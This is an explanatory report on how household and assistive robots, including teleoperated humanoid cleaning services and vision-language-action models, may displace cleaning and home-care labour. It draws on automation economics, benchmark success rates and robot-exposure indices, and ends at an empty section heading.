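# Household and Assistive Robots and the Displacement of Physical Labour

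## What does it mean for a robot to displace labour?

A robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy. It displaces labour when it takes over work a person did, so the same output needs fewer hours of human work. Robots have displaced factory labour for decades, and economists have studied the results closely. Robots now also scrub hospital floors, carry goods in warehouses, drive on public roads and vacuum living rooms. Economists have much less evidence on how these newer robots affect employment, and the least on those in homes.

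### Kinds of robot

An industrial robot works in a factory or a similarly controlled place, usually repeating a programmed motion, like the arm that welds car bodies on an assembly line. A household robot does chores in a private home. Robot vacuums are a familiar example, and humanoid machines for general housework are a more ambitious one. An assistive robot, such as a wheelchair-mounted arm that lifts a spoon to its user's mouth, helps a person with a disability or an older person with daily activities such as eating, reaching or moving.

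The term "embodied agent" describes how a robot works rather than where. An embodied agent is a robot directed by a general AI model, which lets it attempt many tasks without a programmer preparing each one. In *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT researcher Phillip Isola (2026) describes language models (the systems behind chatbots) that use a robot as a tool, much as they would use a calculator. He compares the model to a puppeteer. He argues that language models are starting to overcome the slowness and poor spatial reasoning that many researchers thought would keep them from fully controlling a robot. A humanoid that folds laundry under the direction of such a model is both a household robot and an embodied agent.

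A welding arm replaces people only at welding, whereas an embodied agent could in principle wash the dishes, do the laundry and clean the bathroom, and so take over most of somebody's job.

Some robots also rely on teleoperation, meaning that a person controls them from a distance. If an operator in another city steers a cleaning robot, the cleaner in the building loses the work, but part of it moves to the operator.

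### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, since machines rarely take over a whole job at once. The duties in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Janitors and Building Cleaners*, a page from the US government's handbook of occupations, include emptying trash, cleaning restrooms, washing windows, making minor repairs and locking doors, as well as sweeping, mopping and vacuuming floors. A floor-cleaning robot does only the floor work. Hotel and household cleaning is similar. O*NET's *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners*, an entry in a US database of occupations, lists cleaning rooms, stocking carts and carrying linen as separate tasks.

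Software can likewise do only some of the tasks in a trade. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* that a program can answer a plumber's customer, suggest causes for a leak and write the quote, but someone still has to enter the building, reach the pipe and vouch for the repair. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that a technology could do or is closely related to, not a forecast of job loss.

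What happens to employment after a machine takes some of the tasks? The most widely used answer comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In their framework, making anything requires a range of tasks, and firms assign each one to people or to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate the consequences into these effects:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did.
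- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour when automation lowers costs and people buy more, either of the same product or of something else with the money they save.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as repairing a fleet of robots or rescuing the ones that get stuck.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation has both a displacement effect and a productivity effect, so it can raise or lower employment overall, while new tasks always raise the demand for labour. They use industry-level data to attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their article to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. That evidence covers automation in general and not household robots specifically, so applying the framework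 to homes relies on an analogy with factories and offices.

The three effects describe total demand for labour and don't determine what happens to any particular person. For an individual, the automation of a task, the loss of a job and harm to the worker are distinct. A janitor whose employer buys a floor robot may keep the job and spend more time on windows and restrooms. The janitor may still be worse off if the floors were the pleasant part of the shift, or if the employer now expects one person to cover two buildings. A cleaner who loses a job and soon finds a better one has not suffered lasting harm.

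Jobs can also disappear without dismissals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects an average of about 351,300 openings for janitors each year between 2024 and 2034, roughly one for every seven existing jobs, mostly because workers retire or move to other work. An employer with that much turnover could cut a tenth of its cleaners within a year by not replacing those who leave. The loss then falls on people who would have been hired, and they are hard to identify in any survey.

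### A worked example

Take a cleaning firm with 100 cleaners. Robots take over a share *a* of its cleaning tasks, measured in working hours, and the price of cleaning falls by a share *c*. How much more cleaning customers then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*: roughly, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. If *e* stays constant, employment changes by the factor

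$$(1-a)(1-c)^{-e}$$

The first bracket is the displacement effect and the second is the productivity effect.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that *a* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.15. With the robots, the firm needs only 70 cleaners instead of 100 to do the same amount of cleaning. If the elasticity is 1, the lower price leads customers to buy about 18 percent more cleaning, and the firm needs 82 cleaners. If the elasticity is 3, they buy 63 percent more, and the firm needs 114. The break-even elasticity is about 2.2. The same robots doing the same tasks can therefore reduce or increase the number of cleaners, depending on how customers respond to price.

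The size of the price cut depends on what the robot costs. If wages make up three quarters of the firm's costs, and the robot does its share of the work for a third of what the cleaners cost, the firm saves 0.30 × 0.75 × 2/3, or 15 percent, and the price falls by that much if the firm passes on the whole saving. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price stays the same and employment falls to 70 whatever the elasticity. If the robot is only slightly cheaper than the cleaners, so that the price falls by 5 percent, even an elasticity of 3 leaves 82 cleaners, and it would take an elasticity of about 7 to break even. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so" technologies: good enough for firms to adopt, but not good enough to generate much new demand. On this view, a mediocre cleaning robot threatens cleaners' jobs more than an excellent one that takes over the same tasks.

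A popular argument for optimism is that if machines do 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses a remark to this effect by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and gives the example of a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on the client's aims. But if machines did 90 percent of cleaning work, cleaners' employment would hold steady only if customers bought ten times as much cleaning. If the price fell by 60 percent, that would take a price elasticity of demand of about 2.5. Demand might grow that much, but the remark gives no reason to expect it.

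The formula holds wages fixed, although in practice some of the adjustment may come as lower pay instead of fewer jobs. It also leaves out the reinstatement effect and whatever customers do with the money they save. It ignores timing, though the robots may arrive this year and the extra customers three years later. Perhaps the most misleading omission is competition. A firm that automates first can win customers from its rivals, so it may see very elastic demand and hire more people, while cleaners at other firms lose their jobs. Demand across the whole industry is probably much less elastic, since an office that already has clean floors every night gains little from a second cleaning.

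### Why homes are a special case

When a robot replaces a person in a factory or office, that person was almost always paid for the work. Work in the home is often unpaid. A household robot may replace a paid worker, take over tasks from a family member, or provide help that nobody was giving.

Suppose a robot does ten hours of housework a week for an older couple. Before it came, a paid cleaner did two of those hours, their daughter did five, and three hours of work went undone. The robot therefore displaces only two hours of paid labour. The daughter's five hours never appeared in employment statistics, and she gains time that she might spend on a paid job, her parents or herself. The last three hours displace nobody. These numbers are fictional, and the real mix surely varies a great deal between a wealthy household with a daily housekeeper and a disabled person living alone on a low income.

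The effect on labour also depends on who owns the robot. When a cleaning firm buys robots, it can sell cleaning more cheaply and may need more cleaners as a result. When a household buys its own robot, the cleaner's price stays the same and the household needs fewer of the cleaner's hours. Any increase in demand for labour then has to come from how the household spends its savings, which may not be on cleaning.

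Paid home care falls between these cases. Aides do housework, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* also lists help with bathing and dressing, shopping, cooking, transport to appointments, and keeping clients in touch with friends and community. If a robot has already done the laundry when the aide arrives, the agency, insurer or family can decide whether the aide spends that time on a walk with the client or makes a shorter visit.

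How much care goes undone is hard to measure. The US Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) projects that demand will rise by 38 percent for personal care aides and 36 percent for home health aides. It compares this with the 17 percent employment growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects for the two occupations together, and suggests that supply may be growing more slowly than demand. The comparison is loose because HRSA counts full-time equivalents while BLS counts jobs, and because BLS assumes a labour market in balance, so its projections cannot show a coming shortage. Still, if anything like that gap exists, care robots would do some work for which no aide was available.

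### The US workforces

Home care aides are the largest occupation in the US economy, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and their numbers are growing fast. They held 4,347,700 jobs in 2024, at a median wage of $16.78 an hour. Some work in group homes, assisted living or day programmes rather than private homes. Janitors and maids and housekeepers (including hotel staff) are together nearly as numerous, but their numbers are almost flat. The figures for maids come from Singulariki, a website that republishes the official data.

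| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected jobs in 2034 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,347,700 | 5,087,500 | +17% |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 2,447,700 | 2,495,500 | +2% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,356,800 | 1,362,800 | +0.4% |

Newer projections, for 2025 to 2035, are slightly higher for aides. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) gives the increase as 847,300 jobs, which Nordqvist puts at 18 percent. That is about a seventh of the 5.9 million jobs the whole economy is projected to add. Most of the increase comes from the aging population and a shift from nursing homes to home care. PHI (2025), a US organisation that works on direct care jobs, shows this shift in the older projections, with home care gaining more than 681,000 jobs while the number of nursing assistants falls by 3 percent. PHI also warns that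 the federal budget law of July 2025 will probably cut funding for home care, a threat to these jobs unrelated to robots.

The official outlook for janitors already allows for some automation, with the remark that "high-tech cleaning methods" may limit growth. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics states that its figures are not a forecast, so the projected growth in home care does not mean robots will leave aides' jobs unaffected. The projections assume full employment and technological progress at its historical pace, and the agency adjusts for new technologies only where it has convincing evidence of a lasting change. It acknowledges that these methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past. The projections are therefore most useful as a baseline for roughly how many aides and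 cleaners the United States would employ if robots improved no faster than earlier machines did.

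## What can household robots do without human help today?

A robot vacuum can clean a floor while nobody is home, but household robots that attempt a wider range of chores still depend on people for much of the work. As of December 2026, companies send such robots to customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Beijing and Shenzhen, and a person usually steers the robot remotely or stands beside it. The AI models that control these robots have improved quickly, but the best ones still fail about half the time or more on long chores in simulated kitchens. None of this evidence measures employment.

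### How a current system works

A common way to build an embodied agent for the home is to train a vision-language-action model, or VLA. As researchers explain in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), a VLA takes in camera images and a task description in ordinary language, and outputs motions for the robot. Suppose the instruction is "clear the table". A typical system then works roughly like this:

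1. Cameras on the robot capture the table, and sensors report the position of its joints.
2. A planner, often a language model, breaks the instruction into steps such as "pick up the mug" and "put the mug in the sink". Some systems skip this and give the whole instruction to the VLA.
3. The VLA turns the images and the current step into a short burst of motion, often about a second's worth: where to move the arm and when to close the gripper.
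4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the VLA outputs the next burst. This loop repeats until the step is finished.

Developers train VLAs mostly by imitation. A person teleoperates a robot through a chore while a computer records the images and the person's motions, and training adjusts the model until it outputs similar motions for similar images. This takes many demonstrations. One widely used benchmark, RoboCasa365, simulates 365 household tasks in 2,500 kitchens. *CheckVLA* (2026) uses its standard training set, which has 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks. *MOST* (2026) trains models further on either 50 or 500 demonstrations of each test task.

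Somebody has to perform every demonstration, so developers add data that takes less labour to collect. Videos of people doing housework show how hands approach objects, but they contain no motor commands and no record of how hard the hand pressed. Simulators let a robot fail many times without damaging anything, but they represent cloth, liquids and clutter imperfectly. Some companies also plan a later stage of training, which usually means practice with a reward for success. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Alexander Koch, the chief executive of the San Francisco company Tau Robotics, says that its robots will first learn to imitate people and then to outperform them.

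### Why homes are harder than factories

Engineers can arrange a factory around a robot, so that parts arrive in the same position under the same light and a fence keeps people away. Homes are not controlled in this way. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, gives some examples of what a robot may find there: a cat asleep on the keyboard, a sock under the sofa, cups moved to a different cupboard the night before. Most humanoids therefore work elsewhere. Barclays, cited by CBS News, estimates that companies deployed about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025, 90 percent of them in industrial settings.

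Many household objects are also soft. A pair of trousers takes a new shape every time a gripper closes on it, whereas a steel part keeps its shape. Others are fragile, and breaking an heirloom is worse than scrapping a factory part. A household robot could also injure people. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavy, can fall over and may thrash around while getting up, and that he would not want one near a child.

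In long chores, a robot can complete one step but leave things in a state from which the next step cannot start, a further problem described in *MoMaStage* (2026). If it puts a mug down with the handle against the wall, for example, it may be unable to pick the mug up again. The robot also has to remember what it has done, including changes it can no longer see, as in the three longest tasks in *MOST* (packing fruit, preparing breakfast, and cleaning and storing things after a meal), which take several minutes of simulated work across several parts of a kitchen.

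### Measured success rates

Promotional videos show the attempts that worked, so benchmarks are a better guide. *CheckVLA* tests its system on 50 RoboCasa365 tasks: 18 that need a single skill, 16 longer ones that also appeared in training, and 16 longer ones that did not. The test kitchens were new to the model. The average success rate combines easy and hard tasks, so the rate for the longer chores alone is presumably lower.

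In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a model that succeeded at 80 percent of single manipulation tasks, but only 19 percent of tasks that combined those skills with moving around a room. They traced the failures to bad plans, the robot parking its base in the wrong place, and poor grasping. Fixing these problems one at a time, instead of training a larger model, more than doubled the success rate.

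Tests on physical robots tend to give higher numbers, partly because the tasks are shorter. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) ran each task ten times on real robots.

| Test | Setting | Comparison system | Best system | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa365, 50 tasks | Simulated | 16.9% | 36.1% | *CheckVLA* |
| RoboCasa365, combined skills | Simulated | 18% | 49% | Wang and colleagues |
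| BEHAVIOR-1K, household tasks | Simulated | 14% | 37% | Wang and colleagues |
| Combined skills | Real robots | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 | Wang and colleagues |
| Short one-arm tasks | Real robots | 77.5% | 92.5% | *Beyond Data Scaling* |
| Two-arm tasks | Real robots | 44% | 72% | *Beyond Data Scaling* |

The two RoboCasa365 rows may not cover the same tasks or training data, so the difference between them does not show three months of progress. Scoring rules also matter. *Beyond Data Scaling* reports 86.6 percent for cleaning a table, but that score includes credit for each completed step, so a robot that always left one dish behind would still do well. For sorting objects into a refrigerator and cleaning a stove, *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports progress separately from full completion, which is the number a household would care about.

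The studies also tested real robots only ten to thirty times per task. With 13 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 percent. Showing with reasonable confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure.

Published success rates come mostly from simulators and controlled set-ups. The most concrete measurements from unfamiliar real homes come from reporters who hired a robot. In *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, Hu (2026) describes watching one take about six minutes to arrange four books. It appeared unsure what to do next when it met something unexpected.

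### How small error rates add up

If a chore has *n* steps, and the robot completes each one with probability *p* independently of the others, it completes the whole chore with probability

$$p^n$$

A robot that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes a 20-step chore 82 percent of the time, and one that is 95 percent reliable finishes it 36 percent of the time. An hour of cleaning might easily involve 100 steps, and even 99 percent reliability would then give only a 37 percent chance of finishing without a mistake. Wang and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, since a chain of seven or eight skills at 80 percent each would succeed about 17 to 21 percent of the time. But the fit is partly a coincidence, because many of their failures came from planning and positioning.

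The simple formula is too pessimistic in one respect: a robot can try again. Let *d* be the probability that the robot notices a failed step, and suppose a second attempt works as often as the first. The chance of finishing becomes

$$\left(p + (1-p)\,d\,p\right)^n$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, detects every failure and retries once will finish a 20-step chore 95 percent of the time. If it detects only half its failures, it will finish 59 percent of the time. Detecting more mistakes can therefore help about as much as making fewer of them, which is presumably why some teams now work on it. *CheckVLA* adds a second model that checks the chore as the robot does it by predicting the effects of the robot's actions. A remote operator does a similar job, noticing when the robot is stuck and getting it moving again.

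Retrying has limits, though. A robot can't undo a broken wine glass by trying again, and failures are rarely independent. If a sock is too flat for the gripper to pick up, the second attempt will probably fail too.

The investment research firm Sacra argues in *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* that household robots can be far less reliable than self-driving cars, because a typical failure leaves a toy on the floor rather than killing someone. Sacra puts the gap at four orders of magnitude, which implies that a home robot could fail between one time in a hundred and one time in ten. That seems right for tidying toys but less convincing for a heavy machine that can fall on someone. If a robot abandoned one chore in ten, a person would also still have to check all of its work.

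### Robots in real homes

The best-known household humanoid is NEO, made by the California company 1X. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000, with deliveries to begin in 2026, and promised that NEO would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. For chores NEO doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X "Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely. According to OODA Loop, 1X has not specified which functions will be fully autonomous.

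Early tests suggested that household robots could do very little without human help. When Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern spent a day with 1X's robot NEO before its launch, it loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and fetched water from the refrigerator. According to Компьютерра, a company operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of it. Journalists from the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* saw the robot lose its balance and fail to pick an object up off the floor. These tests are more than a year old and NEO has probably improved since, but we can't judge a robot's AI from a demonstration under an operator's control, only its hardware.

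It is unclear whether ordinary customers have NEO yet. 1X began production at a factory in Hayward, California, and the first robots were to go to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, according to a company announcement reprinted by ohsem.me. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives a target of the end of 2026 for the first private deliveries. Contrary Research's *1X* reports that initial consumer deployments have started, but does not specify how many robots were deployed or in whose homes.

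Tau Robotics has paying customers for its cleaning visits, which began in San Francisco in late July 2026. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) reported that the company had eight humanoids in August and was using most of them for development. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reported that by December the service had also reached Los Angeles, but was still limited to selected households. Tau usually sends two robots to a visit. A person at a central location operates each one and decides when the AI can handle a task alone and when to take over.

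The operator seems to make most of the decisions. Koch told CBS News that the robot doesn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly direct these tasks. He thinks the vacuuming already works fairly well and that wiping a kitchen counter is doable. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the service excludes ladders, outdoor work and anything involving medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay home for the whole visit. A customer who wants the house cleaned while at work would therefore be better off with a human cleaner.

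A competitor, Gatsby, makes the bolder claim that it completed a fully autonomous clean with a humanoid robot in San Francisco in May, according to The Gadgeteer (2026). Yet Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* raises questions about what Gatsby's remote operators can see, which suggests that some visits involve an operator. A single successful clean, reported by the company that sells the service, is also weak evidence of reliability.

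The Chinese company X Square relies less on remote control. Its wheeled robot tidies tabletops, folds clothes and throws away rubbish under AI control in customers' homes in Beijing and Shenzhen. But a company employee accompanies it, and it cannot sweep or mop. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit during which a cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees while the robot spent several minutes folding a pair of trousers. Lin said the robot reduced her workload "a bit".

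The most ambitious trial in 2026 was planned for Wuhan. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (闫, 2026) reported in June that a local company, Hubei Giga World Robot, planned to lend humanoids to 100 ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter. In the company's promotional video, the robot makes the bed, cooks eggs and tomatoes, cleans the toilet and hangs up the laundry. An executive, Ye Yun, said it could complete such long sequences independently in real homes, which would put it well ahead of the published benchmarks. Ye said this before the trial began, so the claim should carry little weight until the company reports how often the robot succeeded in those homes and how often somebody had to step in.

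### The operator as a worker

Cleaning a kitchen with a robot still takes human labour if an operator in a headset steers it. Whether it takes less labour than cleaning by hand depends on the robot's speed and how much attention it needs. If the robot takes *s* times as long as a cleaner, and an operator attends to it for a share *h* of that time, then replacing one hour of a cleaner's work takes *s* × *h* hours of an operator's work. A robot that takes three times as long and needs constant attention uses three hours of labour to replace one. At the same speed, a robot that needs attention for only six minutes in every hour uses 18 minutes of labour to replace an hour.

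Tau assigns an operator to each robot for the whole visit, so *h* is close to 1. Unless its robots clean as fast as a person, the service uses more labour per clean than an ordinary cleaning firm, even without counting whoever brings the robots to the house. Displacement would become large only if one operator could look after many robots. Koch expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

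The cleaner loses the work whether or not the robot needs an operator. The operators who take over part of it need different skills, work in an office without kneeling on floors or breathing in cleaning products, and don't have to live near the customer. Tau's operators work in its own facility, and 1X's were based in the United States when NEO went on sale, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. A company could save money by hiring operators in a country with lower wages. The result would be more like moving a call centre abroad than like automation, because part of the cleaning work would move to another country.

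Operating household robots remotely has drawbacks. Long distances delay the signal, which matters when a gripper is closing on a glass, and Hu notes that X Square's robot became shaky on a poor connection. Customers may also object to strangers abroad looking around their homes. These problems don't seem to rule out remote operation, especially for slow tasks such as wiping a counter.

The operator's job may also be temporary by design. Developers use the demonstrations from every session to train the next model, so operators are helping to automate their own work. Any reinstatement effect from remote operation might therefore last only a few years.

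Koch says Tau is not taking much work from cleaners. He told ABC7, a local television station, that many of the first customers had no cleaner or rarely hired one, so the service "mainly just makes the market bigger". He has an interest in saying this, and early customers of a robot service are an unusual group. But his claim is plausible for now, because a slow robot that customers have to stay home for is a poor substitute for a cleaner.

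### Cameras in the home

Teleoperation and training both require video from inside the home. Tau's robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, and customers cannot opt out of recording. KTVU reports that the company trains its models on the footage without blurring faces. It keeps the video indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion. Once a model has trained on footage from a visit, the company cannot undo the training. Robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and the microphones are off.

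1X offers more controls. Компьютерра reports that operators connect only at a scheduled time and with the owner's permission, that the owner can put rooms off limits and have people blurred, and that a ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. Even so, the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that the first buyers must accept that an employee will see them and their home.

The cameras often record people other than the one who accepted the terms, such as guests and children. They would also record a home care aide who works in the house, and the aide's movements could become training data for a machine that does part of the same job. Fortune (2026) describes a security flaw that gave one man, Sammy Azdoufal, access to thousands of robot vacuums, which he reported instead of exploiting. A similar flaw in a humanoid could do more than expose a floor plan, because a humanoid can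 also open doors.

### The dispute over dexterity

Robot makers and sceptical roboticists mostly agree that today's machines need human help, but they disagree about how long that will last, and hands are the main reason. 1X advertises "Human Level Dexterity" for NEO, whose hands have 22 degrees of freedom, or independent directions of movement. The newer version also has touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, writes that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Christoforos Mavrogiannis of the University of Michigan told AFP that the field lacks good enough hands and the software to control them. Tesla pushed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid back to late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a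 problem*.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, objects that more video alone will not teach a robot dexterity, because people rely on touch when they handle things and video of people doing chores does not record it. The companies could reply that teleoperated robots with touch sensors can record force, and that visiting real homes is a way to collect the missing data. It is unclear how much data they would need.

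Goldberg doubts that current humanoids can do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. He told ABC7 that picking objects up from the floor is still a challenge, and that sweeping, wiping counters and cleaning underneath things are very difficult. He also distrusts company videos, which may be sped up or filmed in a carefully prepared room. His assessment conflicts with Koch's account of vacuuming and wiping. Customers could check who is right by timing a robot and inspecting the counter afterwards.

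The sceptics' timelines may be too long, since AI has repeatedly progressed faster than experts expected, and the benchmark scores above roughly doubled when researchers fixed particular weaknesses. But better software does not make motors stronger or add touch sensing to fingertips, and hardware usually improves more slowly. Goldberg expects robots to need about another decade before they can clean homes effectively, while Koch expects his to work without technicians in two or three years.

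## Which physical tasks and jobs are most exposed to robots?

Two studies of robot exposure published in autumn 2026 both rate driving and warehouse work as highly exposed. Cleaning also seems to rank fairly high, and care work lower. The studies disagree on repair work, which one ranks near the top and the other near the bottom. Both rely on ratings by AI models instead of workplace observations. Most of the abilities rated come from factories, warehouses and roads or from research papers, so the results are weaker evidence about private homes.

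### What existing robots can do

In Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff asked which tasks existing robots can perform. They started from about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations in O*NET. Claude, Anthropic's own language model, then gave the physical tasks one of four ratings:

- E0: no existing robot can do the task.
- E1: a robot can do it, but only in a setting built for robots, such as an assembly line.
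- E2: a robot can do it in a structured human workplace, such as a warehouse.
- E3: a robot can do it in an unstructured place, such as a public street.

Physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working time, and robots can do about 74 percent of that, or 34 percent of all working hours. Most of these hours are at E1, so robots could take over many of them only if somebody rebuilt the workplace. The 34 percent figure also ignores cost. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks.

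Some jobs are far more exposed than average. 최 (2026) reports in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that robots can do 97 percent of packing work. Taxi drivers also rank high because of self-driving cars. Nurses and general repair workers rank low because robots can do little of their work, even in highly controlled settings.

A hypothetical hotel housekeeper shows how much depends on a single rating. The hours and ratings below are made up.

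| Task | Hours per shift | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making beds and cleaning bathrooms | 4.5 | E0 or E1 |
| Restocking the cart | 1 | E1 |
| Vacuuming | 1 | E2 |
| Carrying linen | 0.5 | E2 |
| Talking to guests and supervisors | 1 | Not physical |

If making beds and cleaning bathrooms are rated E0, robots can do 31 percent of a hotel cleaner's job. If a demonstration of a robot making a bed in a specially built room moves the rating to E1, the figure rises to 88 percent, even though nothing has changed in the hotel.

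Anthropic scores each occupation from 0 to 3 by combining its task ratings according to the share of time each task takes. If this is a simple weighted average, a job that is entirely E1 gets the same score of 1 as a job that is one third E3 and two thirds E0. The worker in the second job is more exposed today, because a robot could already do a third of the work without any changes to the workplace.

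Anthropic also found that, over the past 50 years, US wages and employment declined more in exposed jobs than in others, which is some evidence that the index measures something real. But exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, and factory workers also faced competition from imports. Anthropic's earlier report on labour market impacts notes that economists still debate how many jobs Chinese imports eliminated, and that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions. Robots also spent most of those 50 years in factories, so the comparison provides little evidence about cleaners or home care aides.

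The same study estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, the 26 percent of physical work still out of reach would shrink to about 21 percent in ten years. If the same rate held in the past, robots could already do nearly 30 percent of physical work 50 years ago, at least in settings built for them. For household work, how quickly tasks move from E1 to E3 matters more, and the 2 percent figure apparently doesn't measure that. Recent progress in AI could also speed up the trend.

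### Which jobs use the abilities that robots are meant to have

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, asked which jobs rely on the abilities that robotics researchers are trying to reproduce, whether or not any robot has them yet. The economists, from MIT and New York University, built their measure in four steps:

1. They used Google's Gemini to extract a list of robot capabilities from 78 articles, reports and standards. The final list has 16, including grasping, moving over terrain, planning a path and physically assisting people.
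2. O*NET describes every job in terms of 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity or night vision. A small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. It rated every pair 20 times, five times in each of four roles: a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector.
3. They averaged these ratings, divided by four, and added up the results for all 16 capabilities. This gives each ability *a* a relatedness score, *R<sub>a</sub>*, between 0 and 16.
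4. For each occupation *o*, they averaged the relatedness scores, giving more weight to the abilities the job needs most.

O*NET rates how important an ability is in a job (*IM*, from 1 to 5) and what level of it the job requires (*LV*, from 0 to 7). The raw exposure of an occupation is then

$$\frac{\sum_a R_a w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{IM_{oa}}{5} \times \frac{LV_{oa}}{7}$$

Manual dexterity has a relatedness score of 7.00, summed over 16 capabilities. Four of these concern handling objects, and each has the maximum relatedness of 1. Physical assistance adds 0.97, and the other eleven add about 2 in total. Oral expression scores only 1.54, mostly from one capability, communicating with people.

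Suppose that a packer and a counsellor need only these two abilities. For the packer, manual dexterity has an importance of 4 and a level of 3.5, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Oral expression has an importance of 2 and a level of 1.75, which gives a weight of 0.10. The packer's raw exposure is

$$\frac{7.00 \times 0.40 + 1.54 \times 0.10}{0.40 + 0.10} = 5.91$$

If the counsellor's weights are reversed, the raw exposure is 2.63. The real calculation uses all 52 abilities. The economists then rescale the results so that the average occupation scores 0 and a score of 1 means one standard deviation above average.

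Because the formula divides by the total weight, a job's score depends only on its mix of abilities. A job that needs twice as much of every ability gets the same score, so the measure does not rate highly skilled manual work as harder to automate than simple manual work with the same mix.

Exposure scores for the 774 occupations run from −2.38 to 2.11. Pile-driver operators are the most exposed. The top 20 also includes sewing machine operators, forklift drivers, long-distance truck drivers, bus drivers, tree trimmers and people who clean vehicles. Eighteen of the bottom 20 are university teachers, with teachers of foreign languages and literature last. The other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sales workers. Telemarketers are still at risk of automation, but by software.

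Airline pilots rank 14th, which is surprising alongside loggers and crane operators. They rank this high because spatial orientation has the highest relatedness score of any ability, at 11.75, and depth perception is also near the top. Dancers and fitness trainers rank lower than their physical work might suggest because stamina and trunk strength score only 2.08 each.

Exposure falls as pay and education rise. The average score drops from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group of occupations to −0.65 in the highest-paid, and from 0.85 in the group that requires the least education to −1.22 in the group that requires the most. The link with pay is weaker than the link with education, probably because many low-paid jobs, such as those in shops, involve a lot of talking. Occupations with the fewest women average 1.11, compared with −0.48 for those with the most. Sartor and colleagues found no clear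 trend by the share of white or Black workers, and a modest decline in exposure as the share of Asian workers rises. Anthropic also finds that exposed workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid.

### Why the two measures disagree about repair work

Across all 774 occupations, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean an identical order), which is fairly close for such different methods. But Sartor and colleagues rank installation and repair as the fifth most exposed of 22 job families, whereas Anthropic singles out general repair as a job that robots can barely do.

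The results differ because the studies measured different things. Fixing a boiler takes steady hands, good depth perception and a sense of where the pipes run. These abilities all have high relatedness scores because robotics researchers work on them. The rating model was told to assume that the robot already had the capability, so difficulty didn't affect the scores. Anthropic asked whether a robot has been demonstrated doing the repair, and in most cases none has.

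Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists also get high scores from Sartor and colleagues and scores near zero from Anthropic. Bank tellers and gambling cage workers score higher with Anthropic than with Sartor and colleagues, presumably because machines that handle cash are common but the rest of a teller's job is mental and social.

Anthropic's question seems more useful for the next few years. But if robot hands improve a lot, prospects would change most in the jobs where the two measures differ most, such as repair work.

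### Cleaners, aides, cooks and childcare workers

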